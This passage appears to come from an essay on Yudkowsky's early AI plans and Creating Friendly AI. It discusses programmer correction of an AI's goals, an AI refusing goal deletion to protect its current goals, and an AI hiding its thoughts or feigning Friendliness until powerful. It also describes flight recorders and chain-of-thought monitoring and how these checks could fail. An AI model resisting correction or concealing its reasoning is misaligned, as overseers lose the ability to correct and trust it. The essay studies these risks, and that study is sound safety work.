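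Yudkowsky planned to remove the crystalline clarity in stages. In a later version, Aicore Three, the AI would learn the links between labels by studying which notes resembled one another or varied together. Programmers would break the modules into smaller components, and the AI might replace much of the code with its own. In the cash-flow example, such a system might detect the slow payer from a hundred small, unnamed regularities in dates and amounts. The programmer would see the warning but would find no single function that explained it.

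He had several reasons for expecting a true mind to be like this. Chrystalyn would not be able to learn new subjects independently, fit new representations into its design or use symbols flexibly, because a system can only do these things if it can change its parts without waiting for a person to write new labels. Crystalline code was also too brittle for a mind that changes itself. He compared Chrystalyn to a flat picture of a mind, which later versions would turn into a sculpture and finally into a mind. Chrystalyn's clarity was a shortcut for a time when computing power and programmers were scarce.

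He also held the more general view that any kind of thought people can express in mathematics is too simple to add much to intelligence. This is too strong, since probability theory is mathematics and his own later work on safety relied on it. But it shows that he didn't expect the important parts of a mind to look like formulas.

The same change would affect the AI's goals. The plan called for a crystalline goal system in Aicore Two, as a precaution in case AIs that shared improvements over the internet suddenly became much more capable. By Aicore Three the goal system was to be safe but no longer crystalline, so people would no longer find exact meanings in the part of the AI they had most reason to read.

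Meanwhile the AI's view of itself would improve. Chrystalyn could contain subsystems that it was unable to understand or modify. In the final stage, Yudkowsky wanted everything, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design, explained in a form that the AI could understand and manipulate. The plan starts with a program that people understand, and a mature AI might still be able to explain itself to them, because Yudkowsky expected AIs to translate machine code back into source code with names and comments. He left the question of whether people could trust the explanation to his next long document.

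### Correcting an AI's goals

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), readable thoughts became part of the safety plan. Yudkowsky described a cycle by which programmers would repair an AI's idea of Friendliness:

1. Events inside the AI produce data that the programmers can see.
2. From the data, the programmers work out what the AI believes is Friendly.
3. They compare this with their own, better understanding.
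4. They make a change that brings the AI's beliefs closer to theirs.

An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to stop programmers from changing them. Suppose it has three final goals and the programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that a future version with only two goals will neglect the third. This is a loss by its present goals, so it refuses the deletion. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as uncertain beliefs about what is Friendly, and the programmers' statements as evidence.

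He worked through an example in which the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an action is Friendly. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them according to what the programmer says.

| | Action is Friendly | Action is not Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer approves | 72,000 | 100 |
| Programmer objects | 9 | 9,000 |
| Programmer says nothing | 17,991 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the action is not Friendly in 9,000 of them. The one-sentence objection has moved the AI from 90 percent confidence that the action is Friendly to 99.9 percent confidence that it isn't.

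Yudkowsky said he had made up the figures. The result depends mostly on the 9, which represents the AI's belief that programmers almost never object by mistake. If they objected by mistake to one Friendly action in ten, the 9 would become 9,000, and after an objection the AI would consider the action equally likely to be Friendly or unfriendly. Programmers who can't see what an AI is trying to do will misjudge it more often, so an AI that learned from experience would be right to give their objections less weight. Their ability to understand the AI therefore affects how well they can correct it, even if it is completely willing to listen.

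Even if the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises from 90 to 95.2 percent, because the AI expects programmers to comment more readily on harmful actions than on good ones. This reasoning is sound only if programmers can recognize the harm. If they are silent because they can't read the AI's plans, the AI becomes more confident without evidence.

Yudkowsky also warned programmers not to exaggerate. If one in five of the statements they call 99 percent certain are wrong, the AI will learn to read "99 percent" as 80 percent.

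### Records of an AI's thoughts

The cycle fails if the AI hides what it is thinking. Yudkowsky proposed a rule that it never try to conceal its actions or state of mind from its programmers. A Friendly AI would have a reason to follow the rule, because concealment would keep the programmers from repairing its mistakes. Yudkowsky admitted that concealment might sometimes be right, for example if the programmers were about to make a harmful change. But he argued that an AI that thought concealment was justified would more often be broken than right, and should accept this in advance.

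A mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably pretend to be Friendly until it was powerful enough not to need to. To guard against this, Yudkowsky suggested a "flight recorder," which requires hardware that always gives the same result from the same inputs. If programmers record every input and code change, along with the clock tick at which each occurred, they can later reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment.

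The main benefit of recording an AI's thoughts is that people have unlimited time to inspect them. Without a record, an AI could decide to hide its intentions and appear normal from then on unless somebody had been watching at the right moment. A record lets people go back and search for the thought "I shall now obscure my intentions". To stay hidden, the AI has to defeat every tool people have now or later develop.

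Checking the AI's whole history with a flight recorder takes as much computing as the AI has used since it began, so checking a three-year-old AI might take three years. People would also have to build the analysis tools without any help from the AI. Yudkowsky thought only very well-funded projects could afford a flight recorder, and he did not expect to have one at the start.

His less demanding version, the "poor man's flight recorder", is a subsystem that writes human-readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI can't alter. It works only if a wish to conceal something shows up at the level of detail the subsystem records, people can recognize that wish with tools they trust, and the record is made before the AI can carry out the concealment.

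The AI would help to develop this subsystem, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that trusted tools come from people alone. Yudkowsky answers that an AI would cooperate while it was still Friendly, to protect against what it might become. This is reasonable if a fault appears later, but it fails if the AI already has the fault when the work starts.

A summary can also leave out what matters. *Creating Friendly AI* draws goals as neat labelled boxes, but Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the diagrams literally. He wrote that a diagram resembles the AI's thoughts only in the way that a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind.

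If people can't read the AI's thoughts at all, the partial recorder is useless to them, and they can't tell whether the AI is obeying the rule against concealment. The full recorder still preserves the evidence, but the AI may act before anyone has the tools to interpret that evidence. Programmers can still judge the AI by its behaviour and tell it when it has been unFriendly. That helps with harm they have seen, but an AI pretending to be Friendly will behave well while they are watching.

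Yudkowsky argued that fixed rules in the code would not solve this problem, because an AI that can read and rewrite its own code would treat each line only as evidence that a programmer once wanted it there. He wrote that adding a craving for ice cream to such an AI's code would work no better than typing the suggestion at the keyboard. So the more control an AI has over its own parts, the less its makers can rely on built-in restraints, and the more they need to know what it is thinking.

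### What people can read in trained networks

Trained networks do develop parts with different jobs. Yang, Webb and colleagues found components in a language model that solve abstract puzzles in stages. This is some support for the expectation of distinct parts, but weak support for designing them, since the division of labour came from training and not from programmers. The study also covered only one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that the same components stay separate when the model does something else.

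The Othello experiment is better evidence that people can read a network, because the model's predictions changed to match when researchers altered its internal representation of the board. This resembles the programmer's test in the cash-flow example, where changing a part has the effect one would expect from its meaning. But the researchers knew what to look for because they knew the rules of Othello, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a network would represent a plan to deceive its makers.

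Kim and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by strengthening a feature they associated with surprise. They could find a feature, name it and change it, which is more than Yudkowsky expected of networks in 1998. But hardly anybody would guess from the feature's name that it affects arithmetic. A programmer of Chrystalyn would choose a function's meaning before writing its code, whereas researchers who study a trained network find a feature first and then look for a name, which may describe only some of what the feature does.

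Gurnee and colleagues published work in July 2026 on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words. If people could read all such states, they would have something like the summaries that Yudkowsky wanted. But they would find a plan to deceive only if the model could put that plan into words. Yudkowsky's remark about the birthday party is a reason to doubt that it could, since people can describe very little of what their own brains do.

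Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a rough version of the poor man's flight recorder. The reasoning is in ordinary language, and developers can store it where the model can't change it. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This is probably true, since the company had no commercial reason to invent it, but it doesn't prove that reasoning must become less readable as models improve.

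OpenAI's statement is consistent with Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* but raises a problem for his *Creating Friendly AI*. *The Plan to Singularity* suggested that an AI would become harder for people to read as it became more capable, although in that plan the programmers would give up the clarity deliberately. The less demanding safeguard in *Creating Friendly AI* depends on people being able to read the thoughts of an AI that is capable of hiding them.

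The claim that the AI can read and change itself has held up worst. A language model can read the text it has produced, but in ordinary use it has no access to its own weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the AI rewrites only its instructions and tools, which people could already read. The network at the centre is opaque both to its makers and to itself.
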